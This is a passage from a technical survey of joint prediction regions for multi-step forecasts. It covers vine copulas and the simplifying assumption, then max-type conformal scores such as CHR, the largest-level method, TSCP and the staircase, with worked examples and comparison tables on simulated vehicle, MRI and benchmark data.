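Ten steps then need nine pair copulas instead of 45. This cut assumes that, once the current error is known, earlier errors give no further information about the next one. Bedford and Cooke proved that the resulting joint distribution is the closest to independence, measured by relative information, of all those with the same one-variable distributions and the same copulas between neighbouring steps.

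The Gaussian case shows what the cut assumes. Aas and colleagues give the formula

ρ_13 = ρ_12 ρ_23 + ρ_13|2 √(1 − ρ_12²) √(1 − ρ_23²),

where ρ_13|2 is the partial correlation, the parameter of the third pair copula. With ρ_12 = ρ_23 = 0.8, the first term is 0.64. If the correlation between steps 1 and 3 is exactly 0.64, the partial correlation must be 0, and the third pair copula is the independence copula. Cutting the vine then loses nothing. If the correlation is 0.8 instead, the partial correlation is 0.16/0.36, or 0.44, and the cut discards it.

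Over three steps, cutting the vine changes joint coverage little. By numerical integration, three 95% intervals jointly cover 90.3% of trips when ρ_13 is 0.64 and 90.8% when it is 0.8. The effect can grow with the horizon. A chain with neighbouring correlations of 0.8 implies a correlation of only 0.13 between steps 1 and 10. If a cautious driver stays behind the predicted position for the whole trip, the real correlation is higher, and the cut vine makes the region larger than necessary. If errors tend to reverse after two steps, the region is too small.

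For some forecasts the cut is exactly right. In the earlier example, where each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus independent noise, the error of the best possible forecast at each step is also 0.9 times the previous error plus new noise, so earlier errors add no information once the previous one is known. The correlation between neighbouring errors rises from 0.67 between steps 1 and 2 to 0.89 between steps 9 and 10, whereas the formula of Baron and colleagues, also a chain, gives every link the same correlation. Absolute errors also form a chain here, but their pair copulas are not Gaussian, and a vine can use a different family for them.

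### Fitting the pairs and measuring a box

The vine is fitted one layer at a time. The forecaster converts the errors to pseudo-observations, fits a copula to each pair in the first layer, computes the conditional levels with the h functions, and fits the second layer to those. Each fit involves only two variables, but mistakes accumulate. Hobæk Haff and Segers (2012), in *Nonparametric estimation of pair-copula constructions with the empirical pair-copula*, warn that a badly chosen family in one layer distorts the inputs of all the layers above it. They propose estimating each pair by counting, as in the empirical copula. Their estimates can also help to decide where to cut the vine, by testing whether the remaining pairs are conditionally independent.

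When the variables have no natural order, the forecaster must also choose the arrangement. The usual method, published by Dissmann and colleagues in 2013, builds each layer to link the pairs with the strongest Kendall's tau. Vatter and Nagler obtained better fits on real data by drawing many arrangements at random, fitting each on part of the data and keeping the one that performed best on the rest.

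A fitted vine gives a density, but a joint region needs the probability of a whole box, which is an integral over k dimensions. *Stationary vine copula models for multivariate time series* (2020) points out that vines rarely have a closed formula for such quantities, so users simulate. Aas and colleagues draw independent uniform numbers w_1, …, w_k and turn them into dependent levels one at a time. The first level is u_1 = w_1, and the second is the u_2 that solves h(u_2 | u_1) = w_2. In a cut chain, every later step repeats this with its own predecessor. With Gaussian pairs, ρ = 0.8 and draws of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the levels are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.79, so a large error fades gradually. The forecaster can then use many simulated forecasts to find the common level for a joint target, as with simulated trajectories.

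### The simplifying assumption

The copula c_13|2 describes the dependence between steps 1 and 3 given u_2, and it can change with u_2. For example, the errors at steps 1 and 3 might be unrelated on trips with a small error at step 2 but closely linked on trips with a large one. Almost all fitted vines make the simplifying assumption that each conditional pair copula stays the same whatever the values of its conditioning variables. The conditional levels u_1|2 and u_3|2 still depend on u_2.

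Gaussian and Student t copulas satisfy the simplifying assumption. In a t copula with ν degrees of freedom, the pairs in layer m are t copulas with ν + m − 1 degrees of freedom, according to *Using model distances to investigate the simplifying assumption* (2016). Few other standard families satisfy it. Nagler (2024), in *Simplified vine copula models*, reports that the Clayton copula is the only Archimedean copula that does. For example, a three-step Frank copula with τ = 0.5 between every pair violates it. The conditional τ between steps 1 and 3 is 0.11 when the error at step 2 is at its 10th percentile, 0.30 at the 50th and 0.33 at the 95th. Whether the assumption holds can also depend on how the vine arranges the variables. Nagler simulated data from a vine that satisfies it when conditioning on variable 2, and found that it fails for the same data when conditioning on variable 3.

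Real data often violate the simplifying assumption. Nagler collected examples in which the dependence between the birth weights of twins changes with the length of the pregnancy, and the dependence between male and female life expectancy changes with a country's income. Other tests, including one on three sets of financial time series, found no violation. Nagler adds that researchers chose many of these data sets to demonstrate their tests, so the examples do not show how common violations are. *The partial vine copula* (2015) calls it "extremely unlikely" that real data satisfy the assumption strictly, and *Non-Parametric Mutual Information Estimation with Vine Copulas* (2026) still describes the assumption as generally an approximation.

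The consequences can be serious for anyone who interprets the fitted pairs. In one of Nagler's simulations, with four variables and 10,000 observations, the tau of two conditional pairs ranged from −0.9 to 0.9 depending on the conditioning variable. The fitted vine showed strong positive dependence in the last layer between two variables that were conditionally independent, because the last pair copula was compensating for the pattern the second layer had missed. With a milder violation, the second-layer pairs looked almost independent because positive and negative dependence had averaged out.

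For a joint region, only the error in the probability of the box matters. Mroz and colleagues proved in 2021 that a vine fitted layer by layer can differ from the true copula by more than 1/8 at some point, even with unlimited data. That would be 12.5 percentage points of joint coverage, though not at the levels that regions use. By the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, three 95% intervals have between 85% and 95% joint coverage under every copula, so two copulas can differ there by at most 10 points. In Nagler's simulations, the largest difference anywhere was about 6 points for the strong violation and 3 for the milder one. Even 3 points would raise a 10% chance of a miss to 13%.

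The dispute has been bitter, though mostly private. Nagler reports that some reviewers dismissed papers on the limits of the simplifying assumption for relying on unrealistic examples, while others rejected papers that used it because it might be the "next formula that kills Wall Street". He defends the assumption by arguing that a more flexible model may be impossible to estimate. For smooth densities in d dimensions, the error of a general estimate from n observations shrinks like n^(−2/(d+4)), while a simplified vine approaches its limit at the rate n^(−1/3) in any dimension. With ten steps, halving the error takes 128 times as much data for the general estimate and eight times as much for the simplified vine. Alternatives also have restrictions. When Nagler fitted a nested Archimedean copula to his simulated data, its relative information from the truth was larger than the vine's, at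 0.89 against 0.67 for the strong violation and 0.28 against 0.18 for the milder one.

This defence is weaker for joint regions than for densities. The share of calibration forecasts inside one fixed box estimates its coverage with an error that shrinks like n^(−1/2) for any number of steps, with no assumptions about the copula. A vine is useful when the box is not fixed in advance, because it gives a smooth estimate for every combination of levels. It can also estimate joint coverage at levels that only one or two calibration errors exceed, but that estimate depends on the assumed or smoothed shape of each pair copula. Nagler warns that a vine fitted to all observations may understate the dependence between extreme ones.

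### Park and Cho's semiparametric regions

Park and Cho (2025), in *Semiparametric conformal prediction*, brought vines to conformal regions. They first posted the work in November 2024. Their method starts, like that of Messoudi and colleagues, from a list of k nonconformity scores for each calibration example, and then has four steps:

1. Convert each score to its level in the distribution of scores for that target.
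2. Fit a vine to the lists of levels, with a nonparametric estimate for each pair, which gives an estimate Ĉ of the scores' copula.
3. Among all combinations of levels for which Ĉ(u_1, …, u_k) is at least 1 − α, find the one with the smallest sum, and convert its levels back to scores. These k scores are the upper corner of the box.
4. Correct the corner with its influence function.

A nonparametric pair copula has no formula with a parameter θ. *Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation with Non-Parametric Copulas* (2013) estimates one by converting the levels to normal values, averaging small normal distributions centred on each data point, and converting the result back. The vine can then follow whatever shape the data have, including a different tail for each pair of targets.

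The third step uses Sun and Yu's criterion, and the smoother copula does not remove its difficulties. Many combinations of levels have a joint probability of 90%, and their sums may be nearly equal. For two independent scores, u_1 × u_2 must equal 0.9. Equal levels of 94.9% have a sum of 1.897, and levels of 99% and 90.9% have a sum of 1.899. Levels of 100% and 90%, which make the first interval infinitely wide for many distributions, have a sum of 1.900. A small error in Ĉ can therefore move the corner a long way. Wen and colleagues' objection that the criterion does not balance coverage between targets is strongest when the scores are weakly dependent. With fully dependent scores, equal levels of 90% are clearly best, since any other choice has a larger sum.

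The influence function in the fourth step measures how much an estimate changes when the data contain slightly more examples of one kind. For a single score with estimated quantile q, averaging the influence function over the calibration set gives a simple correction:

q_new = q + (1 − α − share of calibration scores at or below q) / (estimated density of the score at q).

Suppose a fitted model puts the 90% quantile at 2.0 metres, but only 87% of the calibration errors are that small, and the estimated density there is 0.1 per metre. The correction divides the shortfall of 0.03 by the density and adds 0.3 metres. Its accuracy depends on the density estimate. If the true density were 0.05 per metre, the extra 0.3 metres would raise coverage only to 88.5%. Park and Cho apply the same principle to the joint quantile to make its estimate more precise in large samples.

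Their experiments include calibration sets in which some labels are missing at random, meaning the chance of a gap may depend on what is observed but not on the missing value. Gaps are a bigger problem with many targets. If each of 16 labels is missing 10% of the time, independently of the others, only about 185 of 1,000 calibration examples are complete. Discarding incomplete examples can also bias the result. If sensors fail more often in heavy rain, when errors are larger, the complete trips come mostly from dry roads and the region is too small. The standard remedy is to weight each complete example by the inverse of its probability of being complete. If half of the rainy trips have gaps, each complete rainy trip counts twice.

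Park and Cho report the desired coverage and competitive region sizes on a range of real regression problems, with and without missing labels. Their theory guarantees exact coverage only as the number of calibration examples grows to infinity. It gives no minimum coverage for a finite number of examples, so Wen and colleagues list the method among those without guaranteed joint coverage.

The method shares two weaknesses with earlier copula methods. It uses the same calibration scores at every stage, and its search tends to select levels where Ĉ happens to be too high. Both effects fade as the calibration set grows. Any error from the simplifying assumption remains, because a simplified vine converges to the true copula only if the assumption holds. If it does not hold, coverage is exact in the limit only if the correction in the fourth step fully offsets that error.

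Vines have had few other uses in conformal prediction. Vatter and Nagler's 2025 list of recent machine-learning applications of vines included only one example from this area, the work of Park and colleagues. *Localized Anomaly Detection via Differentiable D-vine Copulas* (2026) combines D-vines with conformal prediction for a different task, deciding which of two labels fits an example. It gives each label a single score, so the ordinary rank argument applies, and compares that score with a threshold from the calibration set. It calibrates each class separately so that the coverage guarantee holds within each. A vine fitted on separate data can likewise reduce a forecast's errors at all k steps to one number, and split conformal prediction on that number reaches its target coverage even if the vine is wrong.

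## One score for all steps, 2022 to 2026

A vine is an elaborate way to reduce the k errors of a forecast to one number. The simplest way is to take the largest error and calibrate that:

1. For each of the n calibration series, record the largest of its k absolute errors.
2. Let q be the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of these n numbers.
3. For a new series, return the prediction plus or minus q at every step.

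The new series is inside all k intervals exactly when its largest error is at most q, so the rank argument for a single target still applies. Joint coverage is at least 1 − α however the steps depend on each other. For 90% coverage, the method needs only nine calibration series for any number of steps, while the Bonferroni correction needs 99 for ten steps.

As in object detection, the drawback is that every step gets the same half-width. Suppose ten independent normal errors have standard deviations that rise evenly from 0.1 metres at step 1 to 1 metre at step 10. For a 90% target and plentiful data, q is 1.95 metres. The step 1 interval extends 19.5 standard deviations and practically never misses, while the step 10 interval misses 5% of the time. Giving every step the same 98.95% coverage would produce half-widths from 0.26 to 2.56 metres and a box with 1/180 of the volume.

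### Dividing by a scale

The usual remedy is to divide each error by a typical error size for its step before taking the maximum. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021) did this for forecasts of whole curves in *Conformal Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Data*. They divide the error at each moment by a positive scale function, and their score is the largest result over all moments and curves in the forecast. The half-width at each moment is q times the scale there, and the plain maximum is the special case of a constant scale.

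In one example with two curves and a 75% target, using the plain maximum error made the first curve's band too wide everywhere. The second curve's band contained nearly all the data where the curve varied little, but missed many values where it varied a lot. Dividing the errors by their standard deviation fixed both problems.

The scale has to come from the training data, because fitting it to the calibration errors would treat the new forecast differently from the calibration examples. Diquigiovanni and colleagues proposed dropping about a share α of the training curves, those with the largest errors, and setting the scale at each moment to the largest remaining error. They proved that if the scale is computed the same way from the calibration curves, the total area is never larger than with no scaling, and that the training and calibration scales converge as the data grow. In simulations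 with 9, 99 or 999 calibration examples and a 90% target, coverage was between 89.3% and 90.7%, even when the regression model was wrong.

Sampson and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Multi-Target Hyperrectangles*, estimate the scale from a separate calibration set. Their method, CHR (conformal hyperrectangular regression), has four steps:

1. On the first calibration set, find the ordinary conformal half-width a_j for each target j at level 1 − α, with no correction for the number of targets.
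2. On the second set, measure how far each outcome lies outside its interval, e_j − a_j, where e_j is the absolute error. The number is negative for an outcome inside.
3. Multiply each distance by a_1/a_j, which converts it to the scale of the first target, and take the largest.
4. Find the conformal quantile of these maxima, convert it back to each target's scale, and add it to the half-widths.

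The converted distance (e_j − a_j) × a_1/a_j equals a_1 × (e_j/a_j − 1), which is largest for the target with the largest ratio e_j/a_j. CHR therefore scores an example by its largest ratio of error to initial half-width. If the initial half-widths are 0.5 and 2 metres, a trip with errors of 0.6 and 2.2 metres has ratios of 1.2 and 1.1, so its score is 1.2. CHR then finds the conformal quantile λ of the scores in the second calibration set and returns half-widths λa_j, which keep the proportions determined by the first calibration set.

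Another version replaces the initial intervals with the output of models that predict a low and a high quantile for each target. Its intervals can be wider for harder inputs, and it needs only one calibration set. Sampson and Chan compared the methods on three simulated targets with very different error distributions. These are the averages over a million simulations with strongly correlated errors and a 90% target:

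| Method | Joint coverage | Volume | Coverage of each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest raw error | 90.0% | 121,807 | 99.2%, 99.7%, 90.4% |
| CHR, absolute errors | 89.9% | 28,927 | 93.0%, 93.7%, 96.5% |
| CHR, predicted quantiles | 90.0% | 22,087 | 94.6%, 93.4%, 95.1% |

Sampson and Chan also wanted balance, or equal coverage for every target, because all targets are equally important. They proved that coverage becomes balanced with enough data and a good model if the errors of all targets have the same distribution apart from scale. In a simulation with ten such targets and a correlation of 0.9, CHR covered each target 96.4% or 96.5% of the time and all ten at once 90.0% of the time. The Bonferroni correction covered each target 99.0% of the time and all ten 96.3% of the time, with intervals about a quarter wider.

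CHR's coverage becomes unbalanced when the error distributions differ in shape. Suppose one error is uniform between 0 and 1 metre and another, independent of it, is exponential with a mean of 1 metre. Their 90% quantiles are 0.9 and 2.30 metres. CHR has to enlarge both by 8.9% to reach 90% joint coverage, covering the uniform error 98.0% of the time and the exponential one 91.8%.

### The largest level

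Comparing ranks instead of distances removes the differences in shape as well as scale. The method of Wen and colleagues starts like CopulaCPTS, with one data set for the error distributions and another for the joint behaviour, but replaces the search over levels with a maximum:

1. For each step j, let F̂_j(s) be the share of scores at or below s in a tuning set of m examples.
2. Convert every score in a separate calibration set of n examples to its level, u_ij = F̂_j(s_ij).
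3. For each calibration example, keep only the largest level, T_i = max(u_i1, …, u_ik).
4. Let v be the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of T_1, …, T_n.
5. At each step, return all outcomes whose score has a level of at most v.

A trip with levels of 0.62, 0.91 and 0.88 at three steps has T = 0.91. If v is 0.95, the box contains this trip.

Wen and colleagues derived the method from a fairness criterion. Many combinations of per-step levels reach a given joint coverage, and the criterion selects the one whose highest level is lowest. If a combination reaches the target with a highest level of 0.97, raising all its other levels to 0.97 cannot reduce joint coverage and leaves the highest level unchanged. The search can therefore consider only combinations with one common level. Wen and colleagues proved that v converges to the best such level as the tuning and calibration sets grow.

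The coverage guarantee holds for any sizes of the two sets:

1. Treat the tuning set as fixed. Each F̂_j is then a fixed function, and T is a fixed rule that turns any example into one number.
2. If the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, so are T_1, …, T_n and the new example's T.
3. The new T is therefore at most v with probability at least 1 − α. Ties, which are common because F̂_j takes only m + 1 values, can only raise this probability.
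4. The new outcome lies in the box exactly when all its levels are at most v, which is the same as T ≤ v.

The tuning examples don't have to be exchangeable with the calibration and test examples. An engineer could tune on dry roads and calibrate on icy ones, and joint coverage on ice would still reach its target, although some steps might be covered more often than others.

The counterexample to Sun and Yu's theorem has nine calibration trips, a 90% target and exactly known error distributions. The new trip has the largest T of the ten with probability 1/10, so using T gives exactly 90% coverage for any number of steps and any dependence between them. CopulaCPTS covers 35% of trips over ten independent steps. For those ten steps, a direct calculation also gives 90% coverage with T, because v is the largest of 90 independent uniform levels and joint coverage, v^10, averages 90/100.

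A small tuning set can make this guarantee useless. A calibration error at least as large as every tuning error at its step gets level 1, and if v is 1, every interval is infinite. With nine calibration trips and ten independent steps, v is almost certain to be 1 if the tuning set also has nine trips, and it is still 1 in 9% of draws if the tuning set has 999.

### The diagonal of the copula

The probability that T is at most v has a simple form when the error distributions are known:

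P(T ≤ v) = P(F_1(S_1) ≤ v, …, F_k(S_k) ≤ v) = C(v, …, v).

The function δ(v) = C(v, …, v) is the diagonal of the copula. In 2021, Messoudi and colleagues fitted a whole copula just to solve δ(u) = 1 − α for u. The values T_1, …, T_n are draws from the distribution δ, so their conformal quantile estimates the same u without a copula model.

The joint coverage of a box with one common level depends only on the copula's diagonal. For example, the copula min(u_1, u_2, (u_1² + u_2²)/2) has the same diagonal, v², as the independence copula, so two intervals with equal levels have the same joint coverage under both. With levels of 90% and 50%, the joint coverage is 50% under the first copula and 45% under independence.

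Estimating the diagonal also avoids the difficulty of working in many dimensions. If the error distributions are known, the joint coverage for a given calibration set follows the same Beta distribution as for a single target, however many steps the forecast has.

Equal levels do not always give the smallest box. With independent errors they have the smallest sum of levels, as Sampson and Chan show, but the volume depends on the widths. For the uniform and exponential errors above, with exactly known distributions and 90% joint coverage, the options are:

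| Rule | Coverage, uniform error | Coverage, exponential error | Product of half-widths (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest raw error | 100% | 90% | 5.30 |
| Largest level | 94.9% | 94.9% | 2.82 |
| Largest ratio to the 90% quantile (CHR) | 98.0% | 91.8% | 2.46 |
| Smallest possible box | 100% | 90% | 2.30 |

Covering the uniform error completely adds only a few centimetres to the box, whereas each extra point of coverage for the exponential error enlarges it considerably. Unequal levels therefore give the smallest box here. A forecaster who wants every step to be equally reliable would have to accept a box 22% larger.

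### Tests against CopulaCPTS

Wen and colleagues first simulated three targets with normal, gamma and exponential noise, using 10,000 tuning and 10,000 calibration examples. With correlated noise and a 90% target, the independence formula covered 91.9% of outcomes, while CopulaCPTS, CHR and the largest-level method all covered 90.0%. Free levels reduce coverage, but by too little to notice with 10,000 calibration examples.

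CHR and CopulaCPTS had the widest coverage gaps between the best- and worst-covered targets, especially at joint coverage levels of 75% or less. CHR was also sensitive to the quality of its predicted quantiles, and its coverage became unbalanced when the quantile models had little training data. The other two methods depended on the tuning set instead. The largest-level method needed about 5,000 tuning examples to match CHR, and CopulaCPTS needed 10,000.

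The real data were MRI scans of knees. A scan is faster if the machine collects only an eighth of the usual measurements and a neural network reconstructs the image, but the network may get details wrong. In one experiment, the targets were four measures of how closely the reconstruction matches the true image. In another, they were the probabilities that a classifier would assign to five knee conditions if given the true image. The tuning set had 656 images and the calibration set 1,073. CHR and the independence formula need no tuning set, so they were calibrated on all 1,729 images.

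At a 90% target, the independence formula covered 92.6% and 93.4% in the two experiments, and the other methods were within 0.3 points of 90%. CHR's quantiles came from only 32 simulated images per scan. It covered one quality measure almost always, with extremely wide intervals, and another far too rarely. Wen and colleagues made its score well balanced by converting it to levels before taking the maximum. The best-covered target under CopulaCPTS usually had about as high coverage as under the independence formula.

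Interval lengths differed less. The largest-level method and CopulaCPTS gave similar lengths in most cases, but at high joint targets CopulaCPTS's intervals were wider for two of the four quality measures and unnecessarily wide for three of the five conditions. One version of the largest-level method also produced a very loose interval at the 95% target, probably because 656 tuning images contain few errors that large.

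A further experiment used joint coverage to decide when to stop scanning. The machine collects measurements in up to five rounds and stops as soon as an upper bound on the image error is low enough. Calibrating each round separately is not enough, because the scan stops at a round with a low bound, and a low bound is more likely to be wrong. If the bounds for all five rounds hold together with probability 90%, the bound at the chosen round holds at least that often. In the test, the separately calibrated bounds missed their target, while the jointly calibrated bounds reached it with slightly longer scans.

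Wen and colleagues argue that their method needs far less computation than CopulaCPTS because it only sorts numbers, but they report no running times. The difference may matter little. Dheur, Fontana and colleagues (2025) timed nine methods in *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression*, and the two fastest were CopulaCPTS and a maximum-type box.

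### Scaling without a second data set

Both CHR with absolute errors and the largest-level method set aside part of the held-out data to estimate scales or distributions. Reusing the calibration errors for this would break exchangeability unless the new example's errors were included too. Those errors are unknown, but a transductive method can test every possible outcome. It assumes the outcome is the true one, computes the scales from all n + 1 examples, and keeps the outcome if its score is not among the largest. The rank argument holds because the method treats all n + 1 examples alike, but the region can be hard to compute.

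Fan and Sesia (2025), in *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization*, subtract the mean of each target's errors, divide by their standard deviation, and take the largest result over the targets. A very large outcome inflates the standard deviation, which keeps its standardised error below n/√(n + 1), or 2.85 for nine calibration examples. Fan and Sesia prove that the threshold is also below this limit whenever n is at least 1/α − 1, so a large enough outcome still fails the test. Their method, TSCP, therefore needs no more calibration data than a single target does.

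Standard deviations are sensitive to a few extreme errors. Rousseau and Messoudi, two of the three researchers who introduced the copula method in 2021, use quantiles instead. They choose a level γ, normally 1 − α, and let r = ⌈γ(n + 1)⌉. For each target, the base length b_j is the r-th smallest of all n + 1 errors, and the k base lengths form the base rectangle. An example's score is the factor by which this rectangle must grow or shrink to just contain its errors:

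σ = max(e_1/b_1, …, e_k/b_k).

This is CHR's ratio with a different source for the scale. The new error barely affects the base length b_j, which always stays between L_j and U_j, the (r − 1)-th and r-th smallest calibration errors for target j. If the new error is below L_j, then b_j = L_j. If it is above U_j, then b_j = U_j. Otherwise, b_j is the new error.

The exact region has an irregular edge, but two simple regions contain it and therefore also reach the target coverage. The outer rectangle combines the worst cases. The method computes the calibration scores with the short lengths L_j, takes their conformal quantile, and multiplies it by the long lengths U_j. The staircase is a union of up to 2^k boxes, one for each set of targets that might exceed U_j. For each box, the method computes the scores with U_j for the targets in the set and L_j for the others, and takes their conformal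 quantile λ. The box extends to λU_j for the targets in the set and to U_j for the others.

Suppose there are nine calibration trips, two steps and a target of 80%, so r = 8 and the conformal quantile is the eighth smallest score. Four trips have these errors, in metres, and the other five have errors of at most 0.5 at step 1 and 0.9 at step 2:

| Trip | Error at step 1 | Error at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
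| A | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| D | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The seventh and eighth smallest errors are 0.8 and 1.0 at step 1, and 1.6 and 2.0 at step 2. If only step 1 exceeds its upper length, the base rectangle is 1.0 by 1.6. The scores of trips A to D are then 1.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 1.0, the eighth smallest of all nine scores is 1.5, and the box has half-widths of 1.5 and 2.0. The half-widths are 1.0 and 2.5 if only step 2 exceeds its upper length, and 1.2 and 2.4 if both steps do. The staircase is the union of these boxes, so it allows a large error at one step only if the error at the other is smaller. Its area, measured in half-widths, is 3.58, compared with 4.5 for the outer rectangle (1.5 by 3.0) and 4.0 for the plain maximum (2.0 by 2.0).

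### Results on 29 data sets

Rousseau and Messoudi compared the methods on 29 public data sets with 2 to 16 targets, using random forests as the forecasting model and 20 random splits. They ranked seven methods by the volume of their regions at a 90% target, where 1 is the smallest:

| Method | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| Staircase, γ = 0.9 | 2.03 |
| Staircase, γ = 0.8 | 3.31 |
| Outer rectangle, γ = 0.9 | 3.83 |
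| CHR | 4.24 |
| TSCP | 4.24 |
| Staircase, γ set to match the copula box | 4.69 |
| Largest raw error | 5.66 |

The staircase with γ = 0.9 had the smallest region on 12 of the 29 data sets. Its advantage over the largest raw error depends more on differences in scale between the targets than on their number. Rousseau and Messoudi's figures do not support their statement that the advantage grows with the number of targets. The advantage was greatest on a data set of births with four targets, where the region from raw errors was more than a billion times as large as the staircase's. On two data sets of product prices with 16 targets, the region from raw errors was less than three times as large.

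The sixth row of the table is the closest to a copula method. It sets γ to the level at which the base rectangle contains 90% of the calibration examples, so each side of the box has the same rank, as with an empirical copula and a common level. With this γ, the staircase reduced to this single box on 25 data sets. Rousseau and Messoudi conclude that the copula construction offers no systematic advantage over the default, and CHR and TSCP also ranked ahead of it. This fits the earlier example, in which equal levels gave a larger box than scaled errors. Rousseau and Messoudi describe the variant as valid, but their proof assumes that γ is fixed in advance, and here γ depends on the calibration errors. Measured coverage was nevertheless between 89.5% and 96.2%.

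The new method does much better than the 2021 copula method on small data sets. On oes97, the employment survey with 16 targets, the empirical copula covered 62.9% of outcomes. The staircase covered 90.7% with only 50 to 60 calibration examples, although the forecasting models were different. It fell short where a model predicted one target perfectly for most examples. The errors were then exactly zero, and so was the base length. The proofs for the staircase and the outer rectangle exclude a base length of zero. With γ = 0.8, the problem reduced coverage to 78.9% on the births data. Rousseau and Messoudi consider γ = 0.9 safe, but on one set of solar-flare data the staircase covered 87.0% at that setting.

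Calibration took under 3 milliseconds for eight targets and 300 examples, compared with 0.1 milliseconds for CHR and 4.7 for TSCP. But the number of candidate boxes doubles with every target, a limit that does not apply to the outer rectangle. With 16 targets there are 65,536 candidates, though removing boxes that lie inside others leaves fewer than one in a thousand. The 30-step vehicle forecasts of Sun and Yu would have about a billion candidates.

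### Regions that are not boxes

A single score can define a region of any shape. For an ellipsoid, the score is a distance that accounts for the correlations between errors, which makes the region smaller than a box when the errors are strongly correlated. In high dimensions the ellipsoid is smaller even without correlation. For ten independent standard normal errors and 90% joint coverage, it is a ball of radius 4.0 with about a fifth of the volume of the box, whose half-width is 2.56.

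The ball has a smaller volume, but its limits at each step are wider. It allows an error of 4.0 at one step if all the others are zero, so a planner who needs a separate limit for every step would have to use 4.0 instead of 2.56. Wen and colleagues keep to boxes because in other shapes the interval for one target depends on the values of the rest. Their objection also applies to regions built with optimal transport, which maps the error vectors onto a standard shape such as a ball, moving them the smallest total distance, and ranks them there.

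Other methods use a model of the whole joint distribution of the outcomes. Dheur and colleagues compared several of them with two kinds of box:

- Density methods keep every outcome whose predicted probability density exceeds a threshold. The region can have separate parts, so it can cover a left turn and a right turn at a junction without the space between them.
- Sampling methods draw 100 possible outcomes from the model and place a ball around each one. The score is the distance from the true outcome to the nearest draw.
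- Latent methods use an invertible network that turns normal random numbers into outcomes. They run the network backwards on the true outcome and measure how far from the centre it lands.

The comparison covered nine methods on 13 data sets with 2 to 16 targets and 7,207 to 50,000 examples. The density methods generally had the smallest median region size, and the boxes were larger. The simplest sampling method tended to have the largest regions, because some of its balls surround improbable draws. Sampling methods typically took 100 to 200 times as long to compute as the others. The comparison did not include ellipsoids or optimal transport.

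Every method's average coverage was close to the target, but coverage for different kinds of input was not. A density method with one threshold for all inputs did badly, because an uncertain forecast has low density everywhere. In a simulated example with coverage targets of 20% and 40%, the density for the most uncertain inputs never reached the threshold, so their prediction regions were empty. Methods that adjusted the threshold to each input did best, and the boxes were in between.

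Dheur and colleagues prove that a maximum-type box can reach its target coverage at every input in two special cases, given perfect quantile models and unlimited calibration data. If the targets are independent for each input, the initial intervals need the Šidák level. If the targets are always equal, the intervals need level 1 − α. For other kinds of dependence, they need the level at which the diagonal of the copula equals 1 − α. That level can vary between inputs, and a single calibrated number cannot match it at every input.

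## When the dependence changes with the input or over time

A copula fitted to all the calibration errors describes their average dependence, which may not be right for any particular input. Suppose half of a vehicle's trips are on motorways, where an error at the first of ten steps persists, so the ten errors always have the same rank. The other half are in cities, where the ten errors are independent. At each step, errors have the same distribution on both kinds of trip. If the region at every step has coverage u, joint coverage is u on motorways and u^10 in cities, so the average is (u + u^10)/2, which reaches 90% at u = 0.980.

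| | Motorway trips | City trips |
|---|---|---|
| Joint coverage at the pooled level of 98.0% | 98% | 82% |
| Half-width at the pooled level, in standard deviations | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Level that gives 90% joint coverage on these trips | 90% | 98.95% |
| Half-width at that level | 1.64 | 2.56 |

A test on all trips together would show 90% coverage and miss the problem. Methods with a full guarantee have the same problem if they calibrate one number for all inputs. Dividing the errors by their predicted size doesn't help either, since the sizes are the same in both groups. The Bonferroni level of 99% gives at least 90% joint coverage in both groups (99% on motorways and 90.4% in cities), but its intervals are wider than either group needs.

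### The conditional form of Sklar's theorem

In 2006 the econometrician Andrew Patton extended Sklar's theorem to distributions that depend on other information, in order to model exchange rates. Let W be whatever the forecaster knows in advance, such as the type of road. For each value w,

F(x_1, …, x_k | w) = C(F_1(x_1 | w), …, F_k(x_k | w) | w).

The proof is the same as before, applied to the distribution of the errors given w. If the one-variable distributions given w are continuous, there is only one such copula for each w. All the functions on the right must be conditioned on the same information. Otherwise, the formula generally does not give the joint distribution given w.

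For example, suppose errors are uniform between 0 and 1 metre in dry weather and between 1 and 2 metres in rain, and half of all trips are in rain. Over all trips, the 90% limit for step 2 is 1.8 metres, which covers every dry trip but only 80% of rainy ones. A forecaster who conditions on the weather at step 1 but not at step 2 would assume that this limit covers 90% of trips in either weather.

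Conditioning the one-variable distributions while keeping a pooled copula is also a mistake. Suppose the errors at all ten steps follow the weather pattern above and are otherwise independent. When two trips have different weather, the same trip has the larger error at every step. Half of all pairs of trips have different weather, so the pooled Kendall's tau is 0.5, although tau is 0 within each kind of weather. Inverting the pooled tau for Gumbel's copula gives θ = 2 and a per-step level of 96.7%. If the forecaster applies this level to intervals that already depend on the weather, joint coverage is only 0.967^10, or 72%, because both the intervals and the copula account for the weather.

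Estimating a separate copula for every input is rarely possible, because most inputs occur only once. One option is to calibrate separately within a few groups. But with ten groups of 20 calibration trips, joint coverage in each group typically varies by about 6.5 percentage points from one calibration set to another, compared with 2 points for all 200 trips together. Another option is to choose a copula family and let a model predict its parameters from the input, as the networks of Salinas and colleagues do at each time step, but the chosen family may be wrong.

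For a box with a common level, the forecaster needs only one number for each input, the 90% quantile of the largest level T over the ten steps. At this value, the diagonal of the conditional copula equals 0.9. A model can learn to predict this quantile, q(x), from the forecasting model's errors on data it was not trained on. The conformal quantile of the calibration scores T − q(x) is then added to the prediction for every input. The rank argument still applies, so the method guarantees average coverage even if q is inaccurate. If q is accurate, the method gives levels near 90% on motorways and 98.95% in cities. Sun describes the same correction for single outcomes under the name conformalized quantile regression.

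### Re-estimating the copula along a forecast

Dependence can also change from one part of a forecast to another. Sun and Yu address this in extending CopulaCPTS to models that forecast k steps at a time and feed their own output back in to go further. If the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time, every window of k steps has the same copula, so they keep the levels already chosen and search only for the level at the next step. If it is not stationary, they fit a new copula for each window.

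They tested both versions on COVID-19 cases, using a network that forecasts seven days at a time to forecast 14. The target was 90%:

| Method | Coverage | Average area |
|---|---|---|
| New copula for each window | 90.1% | 89.4 |
| Copula of the first seven days throughout | 88.2% | 75.9 |
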